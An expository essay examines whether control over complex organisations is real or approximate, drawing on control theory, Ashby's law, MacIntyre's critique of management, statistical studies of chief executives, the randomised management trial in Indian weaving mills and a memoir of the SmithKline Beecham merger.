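# Whether control over complex organisations and technologies is real or approximate

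## What control is and how it can fall short

Control over an organisation or a technology means, roughly, deciding what it should achieve and bringing that about. Directors claim it over companies, engineers over power stations, and ministers over economies. People argue about whether such claims are ever true because these are all complex systems, whose many parts interact in ways that nobody can work out by studying each part separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites writers who call control a collapsing fantasy and others who hold that humans never had it to lose. The paper itself holds that control is always imperfect but still deserves to be called control. An intermediate position is that nobody is in control but it helps to believe somebody is.

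### Approximations and fictions

Control can be both real and approximate. For example, an office thermostat set to 20°C might keep the room between 18 and 22. The claim that it keeps the room at 20 is strictly untrue on most afternoons, but it is an approximation, meaning that it is close to the truth and has an error that someone can state (two degrees either way) and reduce (with a better sensor or a stronger heater).

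Now suppose the dial on the wall is not connected to anything. The staff turn it, feel they have done something and complain less, so the landlord leaves it there. Their belief that they control the temperature is a useful fiction, meaning a false belief that people keep because they think acting on it helps. There is no margin of error to state, because turning the dial does not affect the temperature at all.

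The idea goes back to Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933), a German philosopher in the tradition of Kant, who set it out in *The Philosophy of As-If* in 1911. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, philosophers remember him best as the father of fictionalism, roughly the view that a claim can be worth using without being true. Vaihinger meant fictions that their users know to be false. He distinguished them from hypotheses, which a scientist provisionally takes to be true and then checks. A manager who sincerely believes in her own control is therefore not quite using a fiction in Vaihinger's sense, even if the belief is false and benefits her. In arguments about organisations, people use "fiction" more loosely, to cover both known falsehoods and sincere false beliefs.

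The main difficulty is that a theory can be reliable in use without being true, as *Fictionalism* (Fine, 1998) points out. So the fact that it works to act as if we were in control does little to show that we are. The owner of a working thermostat could make the same claim as a landlord with a dummy dial. To tell them apart, someone has to find out whether the room's temperature would have been different if the dial had been set differently. And a director who says that the company is "broadly" under control, but cannot say how far it might be from full control or what would bring it closer, has not yet offered an approximation.

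### Setting goals and getting them

Control means different things in different fields. In armies, it is a commander's authority over the activities of subordinates. In management textbooks, it is the process managers use to make sure their staff carry out the strategy. In control engineering, it means adjusting an input to make an output behave as desired. Chin and colleagues wanted a definition that would also fit a political party or a schoolteacher, who can be in control without any machinery to adjust, so they based theirs on goals. They use "entity" for any person, group or institution that can set goals. An entity is in control when it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, any of which will do.

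Control over an outcome requires helping to bring it about and being able to do so reliably. Anyone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want every morning, but humanity does not control the sunrise because it happens without anyone's help. Nobody controls a lottery win either, unless they cheat, because they can win only by chance and not reliably.

Chin and colleagues say that how reliable control must be depends on the setting and on what the people who set the goal decide. Computer engineers, for example, may aim to keep equipment running 95% of the time. One number probably couldn't suit both a server and a school. But a manager who picks the standard after seeing the results can always choose one that those results meet, so someone has to set the margin beforehand.

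To be in control, on this account, an entity has to meet four conditions.

A controller must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or are no longer worth pursuing. A traveller who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can change the route, take a later flight or cancel the trip. If they insist on the original route, they will miss the flight and perhaps lose the holiday.

Control needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding and intervening. The loop can break at any of these steps. A party may plan its campaign on a poll taken before a scandal. A drunk lorry driver may see an obstacle and not brake, and a doctor may choose the right antibiotic but get hold of it too late. Whoever decides also needs a reasonably good model of what they are acting on, or they cannot foresee the effects of their interventions.

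A controller needs requisite variety, which means enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A disturbance is any event that would push the system away from its goal if the controller did not respond. A heater that can handle an ordinary winter but not a blizzard lacks requisite variety.

Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, but only where the two overlap. A delivery company needs drivers who intend to arrive on time. They do not need to care about its plans for winning new customers, and their unrelated personal goals, such as learning the guitar, do not matter to the company. The company controls the driving indirectly, by setting routes, deadlines and bonuses, and by choosing whom it employs.

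The last two conditions conflict, which causes difficulty for large organisations. Rules that make the parts comply also limit how they can respond. For example, a driver who may never leave the prescribed route cannot get round a closed road. Chin and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which more control in one place tends to go with less in another. A company may have to give up control over how its experts work to control whether they solve the problem.

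No entity meets all four conditions perfectly. A plausible goal may still fail, control loops have faults, no system can counter every disturbance, and anyone who works through other people gives them some of the power. Absolute control is therefore impossible. If the sceptics mean only this, they are right, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody controls anything.

The question "who controls the company?" is incomplete, because control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company controls whether the parcels arrive but leaves the driver to control how the van takes a corner. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is the system, meaning whatever the entity uses to pursue the goal. The function returns yes if the goal is plausible and the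 system gives a high chance of reaching it, and no otherwise. The same entity can get a yes for one goal and a no for another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. Control is partial when it holds for some goals, at some levels or within some margin of error, and not for others.

But a yes-or-no function hides differences in the quality of control. Nyholm (2022), a philosopher who writes about robots and AI, tries to describe these differences in *A new control problem*, mostly using cars as examples. A driver has fairly direct control over where the car goes, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur has indirect control. Some things allow only indirect control. Nobody can simply will a bad mood away, but a person who knows that a run in the forest usually helps can go for one. Most control at the top of an organisation is indirect, like the passenger's, but that doesn't make it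 unreal.

Control can also be robust or fragile. On a dry road after a good night's sleep, a poor driver looks the same as a skilled one, but only the skilled driver keeps control of the car when tired and in bad weather. Success in easy conditions is therefore weak evidence of control in hard ones, which makes it difficult to judge a plant or a company by its ordinary years.

Nyholm then lists five dimensions along which someone can have more or less control over a thing:

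- whether it follows their values, wishes or instructions
- how well they understand it
- whether they can monitor it
- whether they can intervene, how precisely and how often
- whether they can change it, update it or stop it

The five need not all be held by the same people. In a company, the engineers may understand the product, the auditors may monitor it and the board may have the power to withdraw it. Nobody then has full control, though each group has a share of it. Whether those shares together amount to control depends on whether the people who hold them work together, and Nyholm warns that these people may not belong to a well-run organisation with a clear division of responsibilities.

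### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things), gave requisite variety an exact form in the 1950s. His model works like a game in which a disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. A controller who always responds the same way therefore gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

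Let there be 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses. Under a given response, any particular outcome can come from at most one disturbance. With 3 responses to choose from, that outcome can come from at most 3 disturbances. To deal with all 12, the controller must put up with at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. In logarithms the division turns into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

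log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

By the same count, a controller, however skilful, who wants one exact outcome can achieve it for at most 3 of the 12 disturbances.

A room with a cooling unit illustrates this. Without cooling, the room would settle at a whole number of degrees from 20 to 31, depending on the weather, so there are twelve possible disturbances. The cooler has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. With the best setting each day, the room ends up at 20, 21, 22 or 23. An owner who wants exactly 20 succeeds only in weather that would have given 20, 24 or 28 without cooling, while one who accepts anything from 20 to 23 succeeds every day. Both have the same machine, weather and skill, so the second owner has control only because the goal is less precise.

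That can be wise or an excuse, depending on whether 23 degrees is good enough for whatever is in the room. This can't be worked out from the arithmetic.

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but does not guarantee that a controller can achieve it. A replacement cooler that lowers the temperature by 0, 1 or 2 degrees would also have three settings, but it could bring the room into the 20-to-23 range in only 6 of the 12 kinds of weather. Having enough responses does not help if they are the wrong ones, or if the controller learns of the disturbance too late to choose between them. The minimum also changes if the assumption fails. If thick walls made the 12 kinds of weather produce the same temperatures in pairs, whatever the setting, the minimum would drop from 4 outcomes to 2 without any new setting on the cooler. A controller with too few responses therefore does not always need more.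 It may be easier to damp the disturbances before they reach the system, or to accept a wider range of outcomes.

Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. If a heater could warm the room but someone has configured it never to run at full power, only the lower output counts. The distinction matters more for organisations than for coolers, and an organisation can lose responses in the same way, through its rules or because some options have become unthinkable. Timing can also reduce variety, since a thermostat that takes one reading a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

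### Control and oversight

Much of what organisations call control is oversight, which means watching and reviewing what others do, with or without the power to intervene. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two more sharply than most. They describe control as happening before or during operation, at the working level, to prevent failures, and oversight as happening after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or give people reasons to avoid the next one.

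A fuel-injection pump works too fast for a person to supervise each stroke, so programmed limits control it. Accident reports, liability for harm and the right to appeal against an automated decision are forms of oversight. An alarm that calls an engineer when a reading looks odd is oversight meant to prevent harm, but it can do so only if the engineer has some way to act. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventative oversight always depends on control.

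They build partly on a review of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who define control as the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe or terminate action, and oversight as monitoring others without doing things directly. Cullen and Brennan also found that boards cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight at once, so laws and newspapers that treat the board as being in control may overstate its power.

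These terms have no settled usage. Manheim and Homewood complain that the European Union's AI Act relies on "human oversight" without clearly explaining what it requires, and that other writers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Nyholm counts monitoring as one dimension of control. Chin and colleagues treat sensing as part of the control loop, and on their account a slow cycle in which a government reviews results and rewrites the rules could count as control at a higher level. Manheim and Homewood would call that cycle oversight. To understand a claim that some body "controls" an industry, a reader needs to know which of these senses the writer means.

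Even with the terms defined, whether an arrangement counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. One can describe the same factory as two systems, with the inspector overseeing the machine, or as a single system in which the inspector is part of the control. The second description makes the inspector a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can veto, what an automated system does. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice between these descriptions as a management decision with practical consequences for how the line is run. But neither description by itself gives the inspector time to look at the goods or the authority to stop the line. Where the inspector only approves decisions the machine has already made, they call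 the result a "veneer of human oversight".

### Four tests

Four questions follow from all this, for anyone who claims control over something and equally for anyone who denies it:

1. Difference: would the outcome change if the controller chose otherwise?
2. Reliability: does the controller meet the goal within a stated margin?
3. Correction: does the controller find errors and reverse them in time?
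4. Change of aim: can the controller set a new goal and get the system to follow it?

Someone controls an outcome only if their choices make a difference to it, so the goal cannot be a foregone conclusion. A dummy dial fails this test because turning it changes nothing. Where choices make no difference, belief in control is at best a useful fiction. It is hard to tell whether a choice made a difference, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from comparing similar places where people chose differently, ideally with the treatments assigned at random. Comparing the same place before and after is weaker, because other things change in the meantime. Making a difference is also not enough for control, since a toddler who pulls out a plug in a data centre makes a large difference to it without controlling it.

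Control can be called reliable only if the controller states a goal and a margin before the results come in, such as 18 to 22 degrees or running 95% of the time. By Ashby's arithmetic, the owner of the three-setting cooler succeeds in either 3 or all 12 kinds of weather, depending on how narrowly the goal is defined, so a verdict is worthless without a stated goal. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, especially in good weather.

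Correction has to come in time. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a day can leave a room cold for hours before it responds. The deadline depends on how fast the damage grows and whether anyone can undo it. If nobody can, someone has to catch the error before it causes that damage. An inquiry that reports two years after an accident doesn't help the people hurt in it, but it may still be correction for the industry if somebody changes the plants before the next accident. Correction also makes an approximation improve, because people can reduce only the errors they find.

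Whether the controller can change a system's aim is the test people most easily forget, because a system can do well on the other tests without passing this one. A heating system whose dial has stuck at 20 degrees will hold the room at 20 and recover from every draught, but a tenant who wants 17 does not control it. An organisation can likewise be good at what it has always done and quick to correct its own mistakes, yet fail to respond to a new director. Chin and colleagues stress that a loop, enough variety and aligned parts describe only how a system reaches goals already set, and that being in control also means being able to set different ones. The simplest new goal is to stop. A controller who can shut a plant down but not run it differently passes this test only in the narrowest way.

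## Indian weaving mills and the claim that managers control results

Company managers make the most familiar claim to control over a complex system. Chief executives take the credit and the pay when results are good, and most people assume they contributed to them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this assumption was largely wrong. In *After Virtue* (1981), he wrote that managers do not control even their own organisations and that belief in their effectiveness is a fiction. Social scientists have tried to measure how much difference managers make, some by comparing chief executives statistically and one group by running an experiment in weaving mills near Mumbai.

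### MacIntyre's argument

MacIntyre starts from how managers justify their authority. Following the German sociologist Max Weber, he describes the manager as someone who takes an organisation's aims as given and looks for the most efficient means to them. Such a manager claims only to be effective, not wise or good. *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) traces part of his thinking to a project in which executives from the American power industry worked through hypothetical scenarios. MacIntyre noticed that, as managers, they left out considerations they might have felt bound to weigh as parents or citizens.

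MacIntyre's next premise is that an effective manager, one who gets results by more than luck, has to know what will follow from doing one thing rather than another. He takes this to mean knowing law-like generalisations about people. A law-like generalisation holds for every case of some kind, including cases nobody has observed, under conditions that someone can state. The equations linking the pressure, temperature and volume of a gas are an example. They fail at very low temperatures and very high pressures, but physicists can say exactly how low and how high.

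The third premise is that social science has found no such laws. MacIntyre examines some of its best findings, including James Davies's claim that revolutions break out when a period of rising expectations ends in a setback, and Oscar Newman's that crime rises with the height of a residential building up to thirteen floors and then levels off. Both findings rest on serious research, but researchers keep them despite known counterexamples, and nobody can say exactly where they hold. MacIntyre argues that calling them probabilistic doesn't help, because the probabilistic laws of physics have precise conditions too. He also points to the poor record of forecasters. In one study, growth forecasts for the rich countries of the OECD based on sophisticated economic theory were less accurate than the crude assumption that growth would match its average over the previous ten years.

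MacIntyre concludes that managerial effectiveness is a "moral fiction" and that "No one is or could be in charge." When a manager acts and the desired result follows, the action may not have caused it, just as a clergyman may pray for rain shortly before a drought happens to end. The fiction is moral because managers present their decisions as neutral and technical when, in his view, those decisions express somebody's preferences. It also helps managers keep their power.

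He foresaw that many managers would say they claimed only to do a limited job competently. He accepts that his argument does not apply to this modest claim, but he thinks such competence could never justify the power that managers actually have. He is arguing against a larger claim to expertise in controlling people and institutions, so his slogan goes further than his argument. A manager who reliably keeps flaws out of cloth is in charge of something, even if she lacks that larger expertise.

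### Why people are hard to predict

MacIntyre bases his case partly on the failures of social science so far, and he gives four reasons why human affairs will stay unpredictable.

New ideas are one source of unpredictability. He borrows an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. To explain the prediction, that person has to describe a wheel, and by then has already invented it. Nobody can predict a radically new concept without already having it. A company whose market depends on future discoveries therefore cannot foresee that market in any detail.

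People also cannot predict their own choices before they make them. An observer with enough information about someone might seem able to predict that person's choices, but the observer has choices to make too, and they may affect what the person does. Since the observer cannot predict his own choices, he cannot fully predict the other person's either. A director planning a reorganisation is in the observer's position, because her staff's reactions will depend partly on what she does next.

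People also try to outguess each other. In a wage negotiation, each side tries to predict the other while hiding its own plans, and may spread false information. The participants may also be pursuing several aims at once. A union leader near retirement may want a job from the employer across the table, while the government's representative may be planning to run for office in a district full of union members. MacIntyre also cites a computer simulation of the Vietnam War whose designers trusted official American figures. The military had systematically falsified such figures, and in any case the Tet offensive upset the predictions.

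The last reason is accident, which no battle plan can fully allow for. Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left more of the command to Marshal Ney, who made serious mistakes.

Events can still be explained afterwards, and none of this requires free will in any mysterious sense. MacIntyre imagines computers that make decisions, compete and exchange information. An engineer could explain every movement in their circuits, yet the machines still could not predict their own inventions, the decisions they had not yet made, or a power cut.

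MacIntyre also grants that much of social life is predictable. People coordinate their days, so a secretary can expect someone to answer the phone in another office. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked a hundred people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in Manhattan, more than eighty chose noon under the big clock at Grand Central Station. People can also use statistical regularities, such as more colds in winter, without knowing the causes. Society has causal regularities, as nature does. In nineteenth-century Britain, for example, class largely determined schooling. Without this predictability nobody could plan anything. But he thinks the best generalisations about people will always begin with a phrase like "characteristically and for the most part".

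Anyone who wanted to make society predictable would need a predictable organisation to do it. Yet research by Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker suggested that organisations do well in changing conditions when staff can redefine their own tasks and when many people hold knowledge and solve problems. This is close to Friedrich Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. Managers who constantly monitor every subordinate tend to get routine work and quiet resistance. MacIntyre infers that no organisation can be both effective and wholly predictable.

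This is a good argument against total control, but it creates a problem for MacIntyre's second premise. If some organisations are effective because they tolerate surprises, then effectiveness does not depend on predicting everything. MacIntyre could answer that the staff deserve the credit, not the manager. But somebody gave the staff the freedom to respond to surprises and could take it away, which looks like indirect control.

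### Feedback in place of laws

Philosophers who criticise MacIntyre's argument have mostly attacked its premise that there are no social laws. MacIntyre published an early version of the argument in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972). Morrison rejected it the same year in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), objecting that it would rule out social science altogether. Lee McIntyre, a different philosopher, later wrote a book defending social laws. He argues that the obstacles to finding them are much like those in any science, and that critics hold social science to an idealised standard that natural science doesn't meet. Roberts, in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences*, agrees with MacIntyre that there are no social laws, but warns that their absence would not show that human events are undetermined.

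Daniel Little's *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences* (1993) suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He agrees that social regularities do not govern events as laws do, and that social scientists explain events by finding the causal mechanisms behind those regularities. A mill manager can understand how a dirty loom spoils cloth, and how a cleaning rota prevents it, without a law that covers all looms and workers.

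But the most damaging reply is that control can be effective without a law that predicts everything that might go wrong. A control loop relies on feedback, which is information about results that the controller uses to choose the next step. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, and brewers made drinkable beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

Feedback does need some knowledge, but surprisingly little of it. Suppose that a mill has 140 tonnes of yarn in stock and wants 100. Each month the director cuts or raises orders by the amount that she expects to close the gap. Let *k* be the real effect of a change as a fraction of the effect she expected. Then, if nothing else happens:

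gap next month = (1 − *k*) × gap this month

If her changes have only 60% of the effect she expects, *k* is 0.6 and the gap shrinks from 40 tonnes to 16, then 6.4, then about 2.6. Her model is badly wrong, yet she is close to her goal within three months. The method works for any *k* between 0 and 2, so she needs to know which way the stock will move and roughly how strongly. If *k* is 2.5, the stock goes from 40 tonnes too much to 60 too little, then 90 too much. If she has the direction wrong, every correction widens the gap.

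Suppose that 6 extra tonnes arrive every month for reasons she never works out. With *k* at 0.6, the stock settles 6/0.6 = 10 tonnes above target, at 110 tonnes instead of 100. Her control is approximate, but she can reduce the error by ordering a little less each month than the rule suggests. She doesn't need a law of yarn deliveries to do this. She needs only a generalisation that holds characteristically and for the most part, and MacIntyre accepts that she can have one.

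Feedback supports only some managers' claims to control results, because it works best when they can try something, see the result soon and try again. A director who buys a rival company or closes a factory may get only one attempt, and the results may take years to appear. Egon Bittner, a sociologist whom MacIntyre quotes, pointed out that accidental influences accumulate over long periods, making it hard to tell what a decision achieved. Short-term results, however, are easy to manipulate.

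Manipulated results are a more serious problem, because they corrupt the measurement on which feedback depends. Unlike a thermometer, a supervisor whose bonus depends on the defect rate has a reason to record fewer defects. Feedback may then lower the recorded defect rate without improving the cloth. The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a related difficulty in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), where he argued that the way people interpret themselves helps to make social events what they are. The same bonus might be a reward to one weaver and an insult to another, and the manager could not tell which from its size.

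### Manipulation and good management

The reply from feedback doesn't answer MacIntyre's moral objection, which is that managers treat people as means by steering them into behaviour that serves ends they had no part in choosing. If managers were better at control than he supposed, this problem would be worse.

Beabout (2013), in *MacIntyre against the Manager*, finds seven accusations in MacIntyre's work: that the manager is a manipulator, a sham expert, an amoral technician, a disengaged ghost, a fragmented person, a cultivator of acquisitiveness and a destroyer of communities of virtue. Evidence that management works could rebut only the accusation that managers are sham experts.

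Defenders of management have used MacIntyre's ideas to answer the rest of his critique. He uses "practice" to mean a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People learn these standards by taking part, and the activity can make them better people. *After Virtue, Managers and Business Ethics* (2023) describes how Gregory Beabout and Geoff Moore came to argue that good management is such a practice. They do not deny the force of MacIntyre's critique, but reply that not every manager behaves like the one he took from Weber. Kelvin Knight, by contrast, reads MacIntyre as rejecting the pretensions of business ethics entirely.

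Managers always manage something in particular, such as a hospital or a mill, so the standards of good work seem to belong to medicine or weaving rather than to management. Beabout addresses this difficulty in *Management as a Domain-Relative Practice that Requires and Develops Practical Wisdom* by comparing management with teaching and coaching. A coach always coaches a particular sport, but can still be good or bad at coaching itself. Managing well, like coaching well, takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for, which is very different from applying laws of human behaviour.

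MacIntyre later became more generous towards managers. In Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work*, Caleb Bernacchio cites MacIntyre's praise for W. Edwards Deming, an American management theorist who advised Japanese car makers after the Second World War. As MacIntyre tells it, each worker had repeated one operation while inspectors checked quality. Deming persuaded the companies to let teams take a car through its stages of production and take responsibility for the result, and both the cars and the work improved. MacIntyre also admired early managers at the BBC who gave programme makers the freedom and resources to pursue aims they had made their own.

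If he was right about Deming, a manager's decision about how to organise work changed the quality of the cars. This claim about effectiveness does not depend on treating workers as parts to be moved about. It also suggests a partial cure for bad measurements, since people who care about the product have less reason to hide its faults. But the evidence is one person's account of a success, without a comparison group.

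### Chief executives and chance

Some years are good for every company, some industries are more profitable than others, and some companies do well for decades whoever is in charge. In statistical studies of chief executives, researchers therefore remove the variation in results that they can attribute to year, industry and company. They credit the chief executive with any remaining variation that is associated with who holds the job. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the classic study of this kind, on large American corporations, in 1972. Many readers have taken it as evidence that leaders matter less than they seem to.

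The method can find an effect where there is none. Suppose a company has had 10 chief executives, each for 5 years, and its yearly results varied at random, whatever they did. Some executives will still have better five-year averages than others by luck, and a researcher may attribute the differences to talent.

The size of this false effect can be calculated. If the yearly noise has variance *v*, the squared differences between the 50 yearly results and their overall average will add up to about 49*v* (49 rather than 50 because the average is calculated from the same results). Averaging over five years cuts the variance to *v*/5, so the squared differences between the 10 executives' averages and the overall average add up to about 9 × *v*/5. Each average stands for 5 years, so the researcher multiplies by 5 and gets 9*v*.

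share credited to executives = 9*v* / 49*v* = 9/49 ≈ 18%

On average, then, executives who did nothing get credit for 18% of the variation. The share rises to 9/19, or 47%, if each serves 2 years, and falls to 9/99, or 9%, if each serves 10. A hundred companies with the same pattern would give a steadier estimate, but it would still settle at 18% of the variation within companies.

In this example, the standard correction is to multiply the share that the executives do not explain by 49/40 and subtract the result from 1. This reduces a measured executive share of 18% to zero, and one of 30% to about 14%. Even 30% would be weak evidence from a single company, because if the noise is normally distributed, chance alone produces more than about 32% in one of every twenty such histories.

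Markus Fitza made a similar argument against studies of chief executives, claiming that much of the effect they report is hard to distinguish from chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied that the effect is well above chance when estimated with a statistical model better suited to the data, in which executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries. They disagree about how much of the effect remains after accounting for chance, and neither side needs to claim that executives determine all of a company's results or none of them.

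Even an agreed figure would not settle whether executives control results. Boards don't appoint chief executives at random. They often replace them in a crisis, and the new one may get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. A good decision may also improve results only under a successor. And these studies measure how much executives differ from each other, not how much they matter. If all airline pilots were equally skilled, such a study would find no "pilot effect" on safety, even though safety would still depend on having a pilot.

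Following the same managers from one company to another partly solves this problem, because it helps to separate the manager's effect from the company's. Bertrand and Schoar did this in 2003 and found that individual managers matter for a range of corporate decisions. They described the differences between managers as "styles". But managers choose where to move and companies choose whom to hire, so this also falls short of an experiment.

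### The trial near Mumbai

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested management practices the way doctors test a drug. They offered free consulting to large Indian textile firms, gave the full programme to randomly chosen plants and compared them with the others. Random selection meant that better luck or markets should not systematically favour either group.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) explained in an early draft how they found the firms. They began with a list of 1,081 textile firms around Mumbai and kept the 529 that had between 100 and 1,000 employees. Of these, 66 wove cotton in two towns, Tarapur and Umbergaon. Consultants from Accenture telephoned all 66. Thirty-four showed interest and 17 took part, with 20 plants in the experiment. All 17 were family businesses, typically about 20 years old.

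The consulting was free so that firms would not steer it towards marketing or finance, but each firm had to commit a day of senior managers' time every week. That requirement could have attracted unusually keen firms. The researchers found no significant difference in assets between the 17 firms that joined and the other 49. On a five-point scale of management quality, the 17 differed by only 0.03 from the 31 other firms for which they had scores. These comparisons can't show whether the directors who joined were more willing to change.

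Consultants spent a month diagnosing weaknesses in the treatment plants, then four months giving intensive help to fix them. They also spent a month diagnosing the control plants, because the researchers needed data from them, but gave them no further help. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, in *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, the programme covered 38 practices, including recording quality defects, maintaining machines, tracking stock and holding daily meetings about problems on the factory floor. Most of the practices help managers measure what is happening in the plant and use that information to correct it.

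Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and stock by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting cost the project $75,000 per treatment plant at half the usual rates, and the consultants estimated that a paying firm would be charged about $250,000. On these figures, a firm could have recovered the full price within a year.

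The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The estimated productivity gain was 15% in the 2010 draft, 11% in the working paper by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), and 17% in the final version. All three estimates were positive, but with only 20 plants, a change in data or method can shift the estimate considerably. The comparison may also understate the full effect, because even the control plants adopted some practices after their diagnosis. On the other hand, part of the first-year gain could have come from staff working harder while outsiders watched them, though this is a weaker explanation for the new plants opened years later.

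The trial is strong evidence against the comparison with praying for rain. If managers' actions had no systematic effect, plants randomly assigned better management should not have produced fewer defects. The trial supports the modest claim that managers can improve results, and the improvements were worth a good deal of money. But it gives little support to the grand expertise that MacIntyre attacked. The practices relied mostly on kinds of predictability he accepted, such as machines breaking without maintenance and people attending meetings at an agreed time, and did not require anyone to foresee an invention or outwit a rival.

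### Why the mills had not done it before

If these practices were so profitable, competent directors should already have adopted them. J-PAL reports in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* that the most likely reason they hadn't was a lack of information, though the evidence for this is speculative. Many directors had never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings and standard operating procedures. They knew that other firms recorded defects and machine downtime, but apparently did not expect doing so to raise profits. Directors whose mills didn't record defects had no figures that could show them they were wrong.

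Some directors meant to make changes but never found the time, and others quarrelled with their relatives about whether the changes were worthwhile. Competitors did not drive the badly run firms out of business either. The owners feared that outsiders would steal, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices in return for a share of the money, so they allowed only family members to hold senior posts or make financial decisions. Each new factory therefore needed a trusted relative to run it. In the 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues report that the number of male family members predicted a firm's size better than anything else. The best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

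The owners kept such tight control of the family business's money that it lost much of its ability to grow, which is an example of the control paradox.

Four of the five researchers returned to the mills nine years after the experiment. They report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the plants given the full treatment had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors lacked the time to maintain the practices. The practices had spread to other plants within the same firms but rarely to other firms.

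The treated plants nonetheless stayed well ahead of the control plants. David McKenzie, one of the researchers, wrote on a World Bank blog that the treated plants had lost about 40% of their original gain in practices, but that the control plants had also dropped many of the practices they adopted after the diagnosis. Eight or nine years on, the gap was still 19.7 percentage points, or seven to eight practices out of 38. The practices lasted better than a cynic might expect, but this doesn't show that the 17% gain in productivity also lasted.

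### Applying the four tests

The mills pass the test of difference more clearly than most companies could, because the evidence comes from a random comparison. The controllers here are the directors, who could adopt the practices or ignore them, and their choice affected how much good cloth the mills produced. But the firms were poorly managed at the start, with an average management score of 2.60 out of 5, against 3.33 for American manufacturers. A well-run mill might gain much less from the same advice. The experiment varied practices and outside help, so it cannot show how much depended on the talent of any one director.

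The evidence on reliability is thinner. An average gain of 17% may include plants that gained much more and plants that gained nothing. To say that a director reliably controls quality, we would need her target for defects, the margin of error she set beforehand and a record of how often results stayed within it. Before the consultants came, many of the mills did not collect the figures needed for such a record. The practices made reliable control possible, but the evidence does not show that every plant achieved it.

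The plants learned to correct faults in the cloth. A weaver or supervisor who sees the defect figures every day can find a bad loom before it spoils another week's work, and the fall in defects suggests that this happened. But the firms were much worse at correcting their own management. For years they had missed profitable changes that cost little, and they started making them only with help from consultants paid for by somebody else. When managers left, the firms often dropped the new practices. A mill can have a good system for correcting faults on the factory floor without anyone checking whether that system still works.

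The trial hardly tested whether directors could change a firm's aim. The firms kept the same range of products, investment plans and staffing levels throughout, and the consultants helped them make the same kind of cloth with less waste. The directors introduced the new practices at other plants they owned, so they could get staff elsewhere to work differently when they wanted to. That does not show they could have moved a mill from cheap cotton to another product, which might have depended more on how many brothers were in the family than on how many meetings were held.

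## A drug company merger and the use of believing in control

The practices that improved the Indian mills dealt with looms, yarn and cloth, which a manager can count and inspect. A merger is harder to manage because it brings together thousands of people with plans of their own. In his memoir *The Paradox of Control in Organizations* (2001), Philip Streatfield describes going through one as a manager at the drug company SmithKline, which merged with the Beecham Group of London in 1989 (Abramson, *SmithKline Beecham*, 2013). Streatfield wanted to know who or what controls an organisation, and he concluded that managers are in control and not in control at the same time.

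### Leeway in the factory and after the merger

Streatfield trained as a scientist and started out as a chemist and line manager. He had learned Total Quality Management, a system in which staff look for and remove the causes of faults at every stage of production. Gilpin writes in *A review of The Paradox of Control in Organizations* that this background had taught Streatfield to expect tightly controlled causes to produce the intended effects. He found it "chastening" to discover how much "wiggle room" people still had, even in high-precision production.

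Such leeway need not weaken control over the product. If a tablet may contain from 95 to 105 mg of a drug, two operators can mix and check the powder in different ways and both produce tablets within that range.

Streatfield went on to advise top executives on the supply chain and became global logistics director of the merged company, SmithKline Beecham. In his account, the merger grew out of several years of dealings between managers, and nobody designed it from start to finish. The most powerful managers made choices that mattered, but they had formed their intentions in earlier conversations. Each move they made provoked reactions they had not foreseen and then had to deal with.

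After the merger, the companies' staff had to develop products together and find a way of working. Gilpin reports that Streatfield understood the difficulty only when he began to notice how much people settled in informal conversations. Nobody directed these conversations, but staff used them to work out what was happening and what to do about it. Streatfield recognised that people also had to make and ship the medicines. But he came to believe that managers cannot control events overall, though they can influence how colleagues interpret them, which gives colleagues enough sense of order to finish their work and plan ahead.

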